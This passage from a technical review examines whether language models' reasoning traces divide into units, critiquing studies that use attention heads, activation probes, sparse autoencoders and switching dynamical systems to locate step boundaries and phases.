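| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The gap between the two kinds became significant only at 512 heads, over a quarter of the model's heads. Since the sentence scores mostly come from 16 heads, this experiment can't show that those 16 do anything special.

*exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, a LessWrong post, tests whether disabling receiver heads in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model changes the counterfactual importance of planning and uncertainty management. It reports no significant effect, but the test used only one problem and 12 rollouts, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

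It is also unclear whether reasoning training produces these heads. Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the base version of their Qwen model, which had no reasoning training. The highest-scoring sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. A Llama-based reasoning model showed no such difference, and the researchers call their conclusion tenuous.

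The position of the heads varies too. In the Qwen model they were more common in later layers, but Bogdan and colleagues saw no such trend in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. JeaniceK and colleagues used the same Llama model on their court cases and found most receiver heads between layers 19 and 31, near the end of the network. Their work still supports the basic observation that some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and extends it beyond mathematics.

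### Blocking attention to a sentence

A high attention weight does not prove that the model used the information. Bogdan and colleagues therefore ran finished traces through the model again while blocking attention to one sentence, in every layer and head. They used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities changed at each later token, then averaged the logarithms of these values over each later sentence. Repeating this for every sentence shows which later sentences each one affects.

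This method, called attention suppression, leaves the text unchanged. It comes closer than resampling to measuring the direct link between two sentences, because resampling also captures everything else a sentence leads to.

In the ticket example, the model works out in the first sentence that a ticket costs 12 euros. If we block attention to that sentence, the model can still get the 12 for "3 × 12" from "five tickets cost 5 × 12 = 60", so the measured effect may be small even though the number came from the first sentence.

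The correlation between the suppression map and the resampling map averaged 0.20 and was positive for 19 of the 20 traces. For sentences fewer than five apart, where most effects are direct, it was 0.34. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy.

Some of this agreement could be due to distance. A sentence usually affects nearby text more than distant text, whichever method measures the effect, so two maps could correlate even if they had nothing else in common.

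JeaniceK and colleagues found the strongest effects between adjacent sentences. Some of their long-range links joined sentences with similar wording. In one case, both sentences began with "The prosecution says" and mentioned the threshold amount of a drug. Attention heads that continue repeated phrases might produce such a link without any reasoning from one sentence to the other.

Suppression also creates a condition that the model did not encounter in training, where a sentence is in the text but later tokens cannot attend to it. Some of the change in the model's predictions may come from this mismatch. JeaniceK and colleagues deleted the sentence instead, which avoids the mismatch but shifts the position of every later token and can leave a reasoning trace that the model would not have written. Bogdan and colleagues offer the correlation with resampling as a check on their method, but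 a correlation of 0.20 is low enough that such artefacts could still account for much of the measured effect.

### How many bits does 66666 need?

The idea that attention marks out chunks of reasoning comes mainly from one trace. The model had to work out how many binary digits, or bits, it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which makes 20 for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count.

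The model's reasoning begins with the answer 20 and then expresses doubt about it. Bogdan and colleagues divide the text that follows into chunks around the sentences that receiver heads attend to most.

| Sentences | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 13–19 | Decides to convert the number to decimal and sets up the formula |
| 20–33 | Calculates the decimal value, 419,430 |
| 34–41 | Works out that 419,430 needs 19 bits |
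| 42–45 | Notices the conflict with the earlier answer of 20 |
| 46–58 | Repeats the decimal conversion |
| 59–62 | Checks the number of bits again |

In sentence 66, the model suggests that leading zeros explain the difference.

Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The model's chance of reaching 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply when sentence 13 proposed calculating the decimal value. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two led to the right answer, and both were plans to convert the number, one explicitly to decimal. A plan to convert the first few digits to binary led to a wrong answer, as did two vaguer sentences that began "Let me think".

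The chance of success stayed low until the model settled on a method. A reader might well put the boundary one sentence earlier, at sentence 12, which raises the doubt with "But wait" and already mentions both converting the number and checking for a leading zero.

Sentence 12 does stand out in the suppression map. Blocking it strongly affects sentence 43, where the model states the conflicting result of 19, and sentence 66, where it explains the conflict. Sentence 43 in turn affects sentence 65, which asks why the answers differ. In a smaller pattern inside this one, sentence 32, which gives the decimal value, affects both the decision to check it in sentence 46 and the confirmation in sentence 59. These links connect different chunks, so a list of consecutive chunks leaves them out.

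The chunk boundaries also look doubtful when compared with the transcript. Sentences 59 and 60, "That seems correct" and "So, 419,430 in decimal", complete the decimal check. Sentence 61 then turns to powers of two, with "Now, let's check". Most readers would start a new chunk at sentence 61, but the published division starts one at sentence 59.

This mismatch probably arises because a peak in attention can fall at either end of a chunk. According to Bogdan and colleagues, receiver heads pick out both sentences that start a computation and sentences that state a conclusion, so someone has to decide which end a peak marks.

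The trace is also less tidy than the account of it. After the explanation in sentence 66, sentence 68 returns to 20 bits, sentence 71 is a question about which answer is correct, and sentence 72 returns to leading zeros. The rollouts consistently reach the right answer only after sentence 73.

The researchers interpreted the attention pattern while looking at the text, so many sets of peaks could have looked meaningful to them. A proper test would set a rule in advance for turning peaks into boundaries, apply it to many traces, and compare the resulting boundaries with those marked by independent readers and those expected by chance.

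Even then, every boundary would fall between sentences, because the text is split into sentences before averaging. Fountas and colleagues' method, which uses attention keys, can place a boundary at any token.

### Preplan and anchor tokens

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) also worked with individual tokens in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*. They studied Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without reasoning training, as it solved grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They sorted its attention heads by how far back each one attends on average, and took the 30% with the shortest range as local heads and the 30% with the longest as global heads. They then averaged the attention weights within each group.

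Windowed average attention distance (WAAD) uses the local heads. It multiplies each weight by the distance to the token that receives it, counts any distance above 10 as 10, and adds up the results:

WAAD(t) = Σ weight(t, s) × min(t − s, 10)

Here t is the current token and s runs over the tokens up to t. Two tokens with made-up weights illustrate the difference it measures.

| Position of the token | Weights and distances | WAAD |
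|---|---|---|
| Inside a phrase | 0.7 at distance 1, 0.2 at distance 2, 0.1 at distance 50 | 0.7 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 0.3 at distance 1, 0.2 at distance 5, 0.5 at distance 40 | 0.3 + 1.0 + 5.0 = 6.3 |

Future attention influence (FAI) uses the global heads. It is the average attention that a token receives from later tokens.

WAAD rises at the start of a phrase, where the last few words are not enough to predict the next one, and falls inside the phrase. For example, the words "by the" are almost enough to predict "way". FAI is high at tokens that later tokens keep attending to, often an intermediate result or a definition. Li and colleagues call the tokens at WAAD peaks preplan tokens and those with high FAI anchors. They describe a recurring pattern in which the model attends far back to begin a phrase, and an anchor appears at the phrase's first token or just after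 it.

Across 70 problems, about 53% of FAI peaks came at a WAAD peak or just after one, compared with 37% when the positions were shuffled. Average entropy was 0.36 at WAAD peaks and 0.24 over all tokens, so the boundaries from attention partly match those from uncertainty. About 61% of the peaks in attention from receiver heads were also peaks for the global heads, compared with the 22% expected by chance.

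Nearly half of the anchors don't follow the pattern, so the rhythm is a tendency with many exceptions. The peaks are also frequent. The 22% chance rate is the share of tokens that are FAI peaks. If "just after" means the next token, the 37% rate implies that about 18% of tokens are WAAD peaks, or one in every five or six. The two studies use "chunk" for units of very different sizes. A sentence of 29 tokens would contain about five chunks marked by WAAD peaks, whereas the chunks in the base-16 trace run from 4 to 14 sentences.

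Li and colleagues tested whether anchors influence the reasoning by replacing single tokens with other likely ones and letting the model continue. They measured the overlap between the new text and the old by dividing the number of content words found in both by the number found in either. The overlap averaged 0.53 after replacing high-FAI tokens and 0.63 after replacing low-FAI tokens, and was lower for the high-FAI tokens in 87% of trials.

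One problem asks how much a man spends on yogurt over 30 days. When the researchers changed "much" to "many" near the start of the answer, the model counted packs of four instead of finding the price of one yogurt, and still reached 75 dollars. When they changed it to "long", the model worked out how long 50 dollars' worth of yogurt would last, which was not the question. Changing "over" to "in" didn't affect the rest of the answer, but it also didn't change the meaning here, as changing "much" to "long" did. Anchors can therefore carry important content, but these examples don't establish whether a unit of reasoning starts there.

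The pattern also appears outside mathematics, but it is weaker. On questions from several fields of knowledge, 49% of FAI peaks came at or just after a WAAD peak, and entropy at WAAD peaks was 35% above average, compared with 51% in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of peak are less closely coordinated because these answers combine scattered facts. In Llama3.1-8B, 40% of FAI peaks fit the pattern, compared with 30% by chance.

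Formatting may account for part of this pattern. Li and colleagues noticed that commas, full stops and line breaks receive extra attention in many layers and heads. They think these tokens serve as natural boundaries where the model gathers information from the preceding text. The model often lays out its answers in numbered steps, so a new phrase, a new line and a new step can all begin together. Comparing the same solution in different layouts would help separate their effects.

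Attention to punctuation could also distort sentence scores. Each score is an average over the sentence's tokens, so a heavily attended full stop raises the score of a four-token sentence much more than that of a 20-token one. Expressions of doubt are often short, and calculations contain many digits and symbols, which might explain some of the difference that Bogdan and Macar's team found between the two.

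### Training credit at the peaks

Li and colleagues then used the peaks to train models with reinforcement learning. They started with GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, positive if the answer did better than the others and negative if it did worse. Li and colleagues multiplied this credit by 1.5 at selected tokens so that training would change the model more at those points.

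One version gives a bonus to preplan tokens, where WAAD changes most from one token to the next. Another gives it to anchors, the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI. A coupled version also starts from the anchors, but when an anchor is easy to predict from the preceding words, it moves part of the bonus back to the preplan token that introduced it. The table shows accuracy in percent for these three versions, for equal credit, and for bonuses on random or high-entropy tokens.

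| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown (4B) | General questions (4B) | Mathematics (4B) | Mathematics (8B) | ZebraLogic (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 48.0 | 37.1 | 39.4 | 83.9 |
| Random | 55.0 | 47.8 | 37.1 | 39.6 | 89.3 |
| High entropy | 57.7 | 48.0 | 37.2 | 40.1 | 90.3 |
| Preplan | 59.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 91.4 |
| Anchor | 60.4 | 49.6 | 38.2 | 42.1 | 93.2 |
| Coupled | 63.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 93.5 |

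In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and the mathematics figures are averages over five sets of problems. The 4B and 8B models have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Attention was a better guide than entropy on every task, and the coupled version always did best. Random tokens are the fairest comparison, because any bonus also increases the total credit. Random bonuses produced more than half of the gain on ZebraLogic, but much less on the other tasks. The choice of tokens matters, since giving the bonus to the 40% of tokens that ranked lowest on the coupled measure reduced the 8B model's mathematics score to 32.5. The coupled method also raised the average score of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which already had reasoning training, from 47.3 to 49.3.

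The gains depend heavily on the settings. With the 8B model, selecting 40% of tokens gave a mathematics score of 43.2, compared with 40.6 for 20% and 40.2 for 60%. With the 4B model, taking attention from the top third, the bottom third or all of the layers, instead of the middle third, lowered the score to between 35.1 and 36.6, below the 37.1 from equal credit.

The middle layers also show the weakest rhythm. In the top third of the layers, 57% of FAI peaks came at or just after a WAAD peak, against 36% by chance. In the middle third, the figures were 52% and 41%. If the gains came from the rhythm, we would expect the top layers to give the best results. Attention in the middle layers may instead identify useful tokens for some other reason, and a token can be a good place for extra credit without being at the boundary of a thought. Li and colleagues present the rhythm as a regularity that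 is useful for assigning credit, not as a full account of how models reason.

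## What activations record about each step

Attention weights show which earlier tokens feed into the current one, and the activation at that token holds the result. Researchers have trained probes on activations at the edges of steps to test whether they encode the step's number, how much of the trace has passed, or what kind of step comes next. Any of these could help locate boundaries, provided the probe isn't just detecting the layout of the text.

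### Step numbers

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* compares three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: a base model, one tuned to follow instructions, and a reasoning model. The researchers prompted each model to start every step with "Step" and a number. They took the activation just before each marker and trained one probe per step number to distinguish that step from all the others.

Probes could easily identify the first two steps almost from the lowest layer, while later steps became easier to identify in higher layers. For step 5, accuracy at the lowest layer was between 58% and 77%, depending on the version, and it passed 90% only after layer 6. The base model already had this structure, so reasoning training didn't create it. Probes trained on GSM8K also reached at least 85% accuracy at their best layer on MATH-500 and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields.

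However, all these texts had numbered steps. A model that is about to write "Step 4" needs the number 4, which it can get by attending to "Step 3" a few lines earlier, so its activations would differ by step number even if the reasoning had no units. Step 1 is even easier to distinguish because its marker opens the answer. The token before it is at or near the end of the prompt, whereas every other marker follows reasoning.

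To test the role of formatting, the researchers let the instruction-tuned model answer without the required format. It still wrote "Step" markers in 64.5% of its answers. In the rest, they applied the original probes at the edges of paragraphs, lines, list items or sentences. When they pooled these answers, accuracy at the best layer was at least 84% for every step. They conclude that the probes track progress in the reasoning.

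That conclusion is doubtful, because most test cases for any one step are negative. If answers average 5.6 paragraphs, only one paragraph in 5.6 comes first, so a rule that always answers "not step 1" is right 82% of the time. The table compares this rule with the step 1 probe, assuming the researchers tested the probe on every segment.

| Layout of the answer | Segments per answer | Always "not step 1" | Probe, average over layers | Probe, best layer |
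|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Step" markers | 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 98% |
| Numbered list | 4.4 | 77% | 82% | 91% |
| Blank lines | 5.6 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Single line breaks | 7.6 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| One block of text | 7.7 | 87% | 87% | 88% |

The probe clearly beats the constant rule only where the text contains numbers. The later steps add little support. No step can be more common than the first, so the rule does at least as well on later steps as on the first, and the best-layer probes for steps 2 to 5 score between 81% and 91% in the three layouts without numbers. The study's control probes, trained on shuffled labels, scored only 59%. But their training gave the two answers equal weight, so a probe with nothing to learn would say "yes" far too often and do worse than the constant rule.

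In the same work, a classifier trained on activations from the last steps predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. This result also depends on format, with the AUC falling to 0.60 on free-format GSM8K answers.

The steering experiments are better evidence that these activations affect what the model writes. The researchers computed a typical path by averaging the activations before each step across correct solutions. When the activations in a new solution strayed too far from this path, they pushed them back toward it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven, but hardly changed on shorter ones. The percentages are consistent with groups of 171 and 65 problems, so the gains would be 13 and 5 extra correct answers.

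They also steered the model along the direction that separates activations before a step from those before the final answer. This shortened or lengthened the reasoning, depending on which way they steered, and at moderate strength it changed accuracy by about one percentage point. Strong steering sent the model into repetitive loops. The model therefore seems to have an internal signal for ending its reasoning, though this covers only the last boundary in a trace.

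### How far through the trace

Activations also carry information about a token's position in the trace. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided traces from three reasoning models into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to tell which part a token came from. On traces of up to 16,000 tokens, the probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, where random guessing would give 10%. The best probe was off by 1.1 parts on average, compared with 2.5 for always guessing the fifth part.

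On longer traces, the probes for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, were only about 13% accurate and missed by about three parts, which is worse than always guessing the middle. Probes that mostly measured the number of tokens so far would be expected to fail this way, because token 12,000 is near the end of a typical long training trace but only halfway through a 24,000-token one. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that the probes may reflect token position and expected length more than progress in the reasoning.

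Position in the trace can confound any study of boundaries. Step 5 always comes after step 2, plans tend to come early, and conclusions come late. If boundaries are also more common in some parts of a trace than in others, a probe could beat chance at finding them just by estimating how much of the trace has passed. Researchers can check for this by measuring how well position alone predicts boundaries.

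*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) includes such a test for probes that identify kinds of reasoning. One classifier received only which of 50 equal intervals of the trace a span covered. It did well on operations that usually occur at a particular point in the trace, such as extracting information from the question and giving the final answer. Probes on activations still beat it for every operation in all three models, and they also worked when the researchers compared only spans from the same fifth of the trace. In *ROM*, position predicted solution boundaries no better than chance. At least for these labels, activations therefore contain information beyond position.

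### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the researcher has labelled. Sparse autoencoders look for structure without labels, by describing each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. With h as the activation, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = V z + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of V is its direction. Training chooses W, V, b and c to make the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most of z at zero, for example by minimising

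‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. An activation in the middle of "Wait, 12 × 3 is 36" might be represented as 4.0 times a direction for arithmetic plus 2.5 times a direction for corrections, with thousands of other features at zero. Someone assigns the labels "arithmetic" and "corrections" afterwards by reading the passages where each feature is most active.

Most sparse autoencoders describe single tokens. Several groups have trained them on longer units to get features that describe whole steps.

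In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations over each sentence. They allowed only 5 to 50 features, assuming that each sentence involves one to three kinds of reasoning. A language model then named each feature from example sentences. In tests on nine reasoning models, the quality of the categories levelled off at about 10 to 20 features.

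Small sets of features are reproducible. When Venhoff and colleagues trained a 15-feature autoencoder five times from different random starting points, an average of 93% of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a label written by a person.

They then tried to turn base models into reasoning models by training a vector for each category that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning. The base model wrote the text. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, they used the autoencoder to pick a category from the reasoning model's activation and added the matching vector. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models for four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four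 trained to imitate another model's traces.

The timing of the steering also mattered. Adding vectors at random tokens, rather than at tokens where two models disagreed, reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to 28% for a 32-billion-parameter model and made a 1.5-billion-parameter model do worse than with no steering. The experiment therefore supports the categories and the importance of timing. It does not show that sentences are the right units, because the tokens where the models disagreed can fall anywhere in a sentence.

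In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split traces into steps at line breaks and used only the activation at the line-break token for each step. Their autoencoder had 2,048 features. GPT-5 labelled the steps as reflection, backtracking or neither, and the features most active for reflection and backtracking formed clusters.

Steering along the reflection features changed how often a 1.5-billion-parameter model reflected on problems from AIME 2025. It averaged 90.5 reflection steps without steering, 58.6 with the strongest suppression and 166.9 with the strongest amplification. Zhang and colleagues also searched for features that lower entropy and found a "confidence" direction that reduced reflection steps to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem in 30.

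These effects may be better evidence about the next word than about the step. Zhang and colleagues steered the final layer at the last token of each step, and the model computes next-token probabilities directly from that layer. A direction that makes "Wait" more likely as the next token would produce more reflection, whether or not it represents reflection in any deeper sense. Steering towards confidence did make "Wait" and "Alternatively" rarer at the start of steps and numbers more common.

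### A comparison with token-level features

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, tried to isolate what each step adds to the text before it. They split solutions into steps at punctuation or line breaks. An encoder reads the earlier text and the current step and compresses them into a sparse vector. A decoder has to reproduce the step from that vector and the earlier text, so the vector only needs to carry what is new.

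They trained probes on these vectors and on features from token-level autoencoders. For the token-level features, they used either the last token of the step or a learned combination of all its tokens. The table shows two of the properties they tested on GSM8K and the correctness results for both problem sets. Perplexity expresses the probe's uncertainty as, roughly, a number of equally likely words.

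| Property | Simple baseline | Token-level, last token | Token-level, combined | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step is correct, GSM8K (accuracy) | 70.5% | 72.4% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Step is correct, MATH-500 (accuracy) | 70.7% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Step length, GSM8K (error in tokens) | 28.0 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| First token, GSM8K (perplexity) | 61.0 | 103.5 | 61.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

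The step-level features have a large lead on step length and first token, but the training setup nearly guarantees this. The encoder processes the whole step and is trained to pass on whatever the decoder needs to reconstruct it, including its first word and where it ends. On correctness, which isn't needed for reconstruction, the step-level features have a modest lead on GSM8K and none on MATH-500.

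Yang and colleagues infer that language models partly represent these properties before generating a step. Their design can't show this because the encoder receives each step only after it is complete. The encoder is also a separate network, initialized from a small language model and then trained on a new task, so its vectors may not match the activations of a model that is reasoning.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use steps at all, and instead trains autoencoders on ordinary text in chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One version reconstructs the average activation of a chunk, and another predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. In a random sample of features from the first version, 34.8% stood for a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% for a token-level autoencoder. Because the chunk lengths are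 arbitrary, the features can describe a passage's content but can't show where the passage begins or ends.

The four methods make different assumptions about units:

| Method | Unit | What the autoencoder receives |
|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Sentence | Average activation over the sentence |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text between line breaks | Activation at the line break |
| Yang and colleagues | Text between punctuation marks or line breaks | The text of the step and everything before it |
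| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Chunk of 32 to 512 tokens | Average activation over the chunk |

All of them set the boundaries between steps before training. At most, they could show where one kind of step changes to another, which could justify merging neighbouring units but not splitting one.

### Do the features detect reasoning or wording?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) question whether such features represent reasoning at all. They studied token-level autoencoders in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text, a common way to find "reasoning features".

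The first experiment took words or short phrases on which each feature was most active in reasoning traces, and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. These few words were enough to make between 45% and 90% of the features significantly more active, across different combinations.

The second experiment tested features that had passed the first. A language model generated a hypothesis about what each feature detects, then tried to produce two kinds of counterexamples. It wrote passages without reasoning that should activate the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning passages to keep their meaning but stop the feature from activating. None of the 248 features passed. Many activated on set phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

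Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that every reasoning passage contains the same cue, such as the word "wait", and that everything else about the reasoning varies from passage to passage. If the available directions are at right angles, the penalty λ Σ |zᵢ| shrinks every entry of z by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ = 1, the autoencoder keeps a cue of size 1 but shrinks it to 0.5. If the rest of the activation has size 2 but is spread randomly over 100 directions, a typical entry is only 0.2. The autoencoder then loses most of the reasoning, because about 99% of these entries are below 0.5 and are set to zero.

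The test is demanding because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature that is right in nearly all natural text could still fail. The test was also for single features that detect reasoning in general, and a model could spread the relevant information over many features, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A model could also have a signal for the end of a step even if it has no feature for reasoning.

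Features of longer units may also be less sensitive to changes in wording. Wang, Yang and colleagues rewrote backtracking passages to remove words like "wait" but keep the change of plan. A feature from their chunk-average autoencoder still detected 66% of the passages, while features from two token-level autoencoders detected fewer than 5%. The chunk-average feature also rarely responded to passages that kept the cue words without the change of plan. On the original passages, however, one of the token-level autoencoders had the best recall over all the relations tested. The rewrites changed wording inside passages, so they don't show whether a feature can detect a boundary without help from the layout.

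### Separating thought from layout

Layout and content are hard to separate because they usually change together. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) cites an analysis of MATH-500 traces in which about 90% of the occurrences of "Wait" and over 92% of those of "Alternatively" come after a blank line. A probe that responds only to blank lines, or only to changes of direction, will therefore appear to detect both.

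An experiment could break the link by changing the layout and keeping the words. In the ticket trace, the sentence "Wait, children pay half" begins a new paragraph and corrects the argument. A second blank line, before "3 × 12 + 2 × 6 = 48", falls in the middle of a sentence. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Train a boundary probe on traces in their original layout, with boundaries marked by people who saw the text without line breaks.
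2. Make one copy of each new trace with all line breaks replaced by spaces, and another with the breaks moved to places where the thought continues. Make further copies with full stops removed or changed to commas.
3. Run every copy through the model and apply the probe at the same words in each, because the line-break token no longer exists in some of them.
4. Compare the scores at the old boundaries with those at the new breaks, and with a baseline that uses only position.

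If the probe detects a change of thought, its score should stay high before "Wait" even without the blank line, and stay low at a break in the middle of a calculation. If it detects layout, its score should be high at breaks and low elsewhere.

If the signal vanished, the result would still be ambiguous, because the model would probably not have written the altered traces itself, and Macar and colleagues found that models can treat inserted sentences very differently from their own. It would help to repeat the test on traces that the model wrote as a single paragraph, either on request or after training.

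No published study appears to have run this experiment. The free-format test in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* comes close, since it applies probes trained on one layout to others. But it still uses layout to place the boundaries, and its probes predict the step's number rather than whether a boundary is present. When the text has no numbers, they do barely better than a constant answer. *ROM* controls for wording and position but doesn't move the line breaks. One of its results holds the type of boundary fixed. Activations distinguished the ends of correct solutions from the ends of wrong ones, while a classifier using only words was near chance. Layout is unlikely to explain that difference, but the boundaries were given in advance, so the result only concerns what activations contain at them.

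An easier test would not require altering any text. Hwang and colleagues have already sorted blank lines into those that mark a transition and those that don't. One could train a probe to distinguish the two groups using the activation at the blank line, before the model has written the next word. The layout at that point is the same in every case, so a probe that succeeded would have to be using something other than layout.

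## Whether activations fall into distinct phases

Besides probing single steps, researchers have followed activations through whole traces to see whether they pass through a few distinct phases, such as setting up a problem, calculating and checking. A phase would be a unit larger than a sentence. Two groups fitted similar statistical models to activations from the same language model and reached opposite conclusions about whether these phases exist.

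### Switching dynamical systems

Both groups used switching dynamical systems. *Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics* (2025) traces these models to a 1970 paper by Ackerson and Fu and describes them as a way to break a complicated series into pieces that each follow a simple linear rule.

At every step the system is in one of K hidden regimes. From regime i it moves to regime j with probability T(i, j). The current regime s also decides how the visible state z, here a compressed activation, changes:

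z(new) = A_s z(old) + b_s + noise

Each regime has its own matrix A and vector b. *Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, an online introduction, explains the model as a combination of two older ones, neither of which can both switch between regimes and follow a smoothly changing quantity. The hidden Markov model provides the switching, and the linear system follows the quantity.

Suppose that z is a single number and there are two regimes. While the model calculates, z halves at every sentence. While it checks, z halves and then gains 5, so it moves towards 10. Either regime continues with a probability of 0.8, which makes it last five sentences on average. Without noise, a trace might go like this:

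| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime | calculate | calculate | check | check | check | calculate | calculate |
| z | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Sentences 3 and 6 have similar values of z but different regimes, because a regime determines how the activation moves, not where it is.

A researcher sees only the bottom row. The usual fitting method starts with a guess at the rules, estimates how probable each regime is at each sentence, recalculates the rules from those probabilities, and repeats. Researchers choose the number of regimes, K, by trying several values and keeping the one that fits best after a penalty for extra parameters.

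A switching model can fit well even if the regimes don't exist. Suppose z starts at 0.1 and always follows the smooth rule z(new) = 1.5z − 0.5z². It rises slowly, then faster, and then levels off near 1. Two straight lines, one for low values and one for high values, fit this rule about four times as closely as one line does. With enough data, fitting a switching model would therefore produce an early regime and a late one, each lasting several steps, with a sharp boundary between them.

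### Two studies that found regimes

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) collected about 9,800 traces from eight models that predate today's reasoning models, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B. They took the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence and reduced it to 40 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. These captured about half of the variance.

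A single linear rule predicted the next activation with an R² of 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its errors formed clusters, which suggested that the activations followed more than one rule. A system with four regimes reached 0.68 on new traces. The rules carried over better between tasks than between models. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K scored 0.73 on that task and 0.65 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only 0.48 for Mistral-7B on GSM8K.

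Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the regimes as phases such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis and failure loops. They did not check these names against labelled sentences. Their traces average only about four moves between sentences (40,000 moves in 9,800 traces), which leaves little room for phases. Because the data mix several models and tasks, some clusters could reflect differences between models or tasks rather than phases.

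Harrasse and colleagues compared four base models with versions trained for reasoning, on three sets of mathematics problems and one of general questions. They compressed the activations at sentence ends with CEBRA, a method from neuroscience. CEBRA trains a small encoder network to produce similar outputs for neighbouring sentences of a trace, and different outputs for distant sentences or sentences from other problems. They fitted switching systems to these outputs and averaged the results over the four datasets.

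| Model pair | Regimes, base | Regimes, reasoning | Chance of staying, base | Chance of staying, reasoning | Distance from random switching, base | Distance from random switching, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.6 | 5.3 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Qwen, 14B | 3.0 | 5.8 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Qwen and QwQ, 32B | 5.3 | 5.6 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

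The last two columns measure how far the transition probabilities are from those of a system that jumps to every regime equally often. Harrasse and colleagues consider the increase in these measures their most consistent evidence that reasoning training gives a model a richer internal organisation.

But this measure adds almost nothing to the other columns. If no single switch has a probability above 1/K, the distance equals the chance of staying minus 1/K. That formula reproduces all eight values to within 0.02. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chance of staying hardly changed, and the distance rose because the number of regimes nearly doubled. The measure also can't show whether the regimes follow one another in a particular order, as phases of reasoning presumably would.

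### A study that found no phases

In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, Gupta and Kumar studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that Harrasse and colleagues also used. They fitted switching systems to its layer-16 activations in 997 traces for MATH problems and compared the resulting regimes with phases of reasoning. The normalised mutual information was at most 0.005 in all three experimental conditions. If there were two equally common phases and two equally common regimes, a score of 0.005 would mean that one regime contained 54% of one phase and 46% of the other.

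The regimes instead tracked position in the trace and token type. The boundaries between phases corresponded to only a small shift in the activations, 0.29 standard deviations along the second principal component. Two bell curves that far apart still overlap by 88%. Gupta and Kumar conclude that reasoning is a continuous process and that methods based on discrete phases will describe it badly.

That conclusion goes further than the result. Low mutual information shows that the regimes do not match one set of phases, but the activations could still switch abruptly between states of another kind. Gupta and Kumar also found that the principal components are unrelated to the directions that best separate the phases, which they say is why standard compression methods discard the phase signal. If compression had already removed that signal, the switching system could not have found the phases,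 whether or not they were discrete.

| | Carson and Reisizadeh | Harrasse and colleagues | Gupta and Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight older models | Four base and reasoning pairs | One reasoning model |
| Layer | Last | Mostly the last | Middle |
| Compression | PCA | Contrastive encoder | Apparently PCA |
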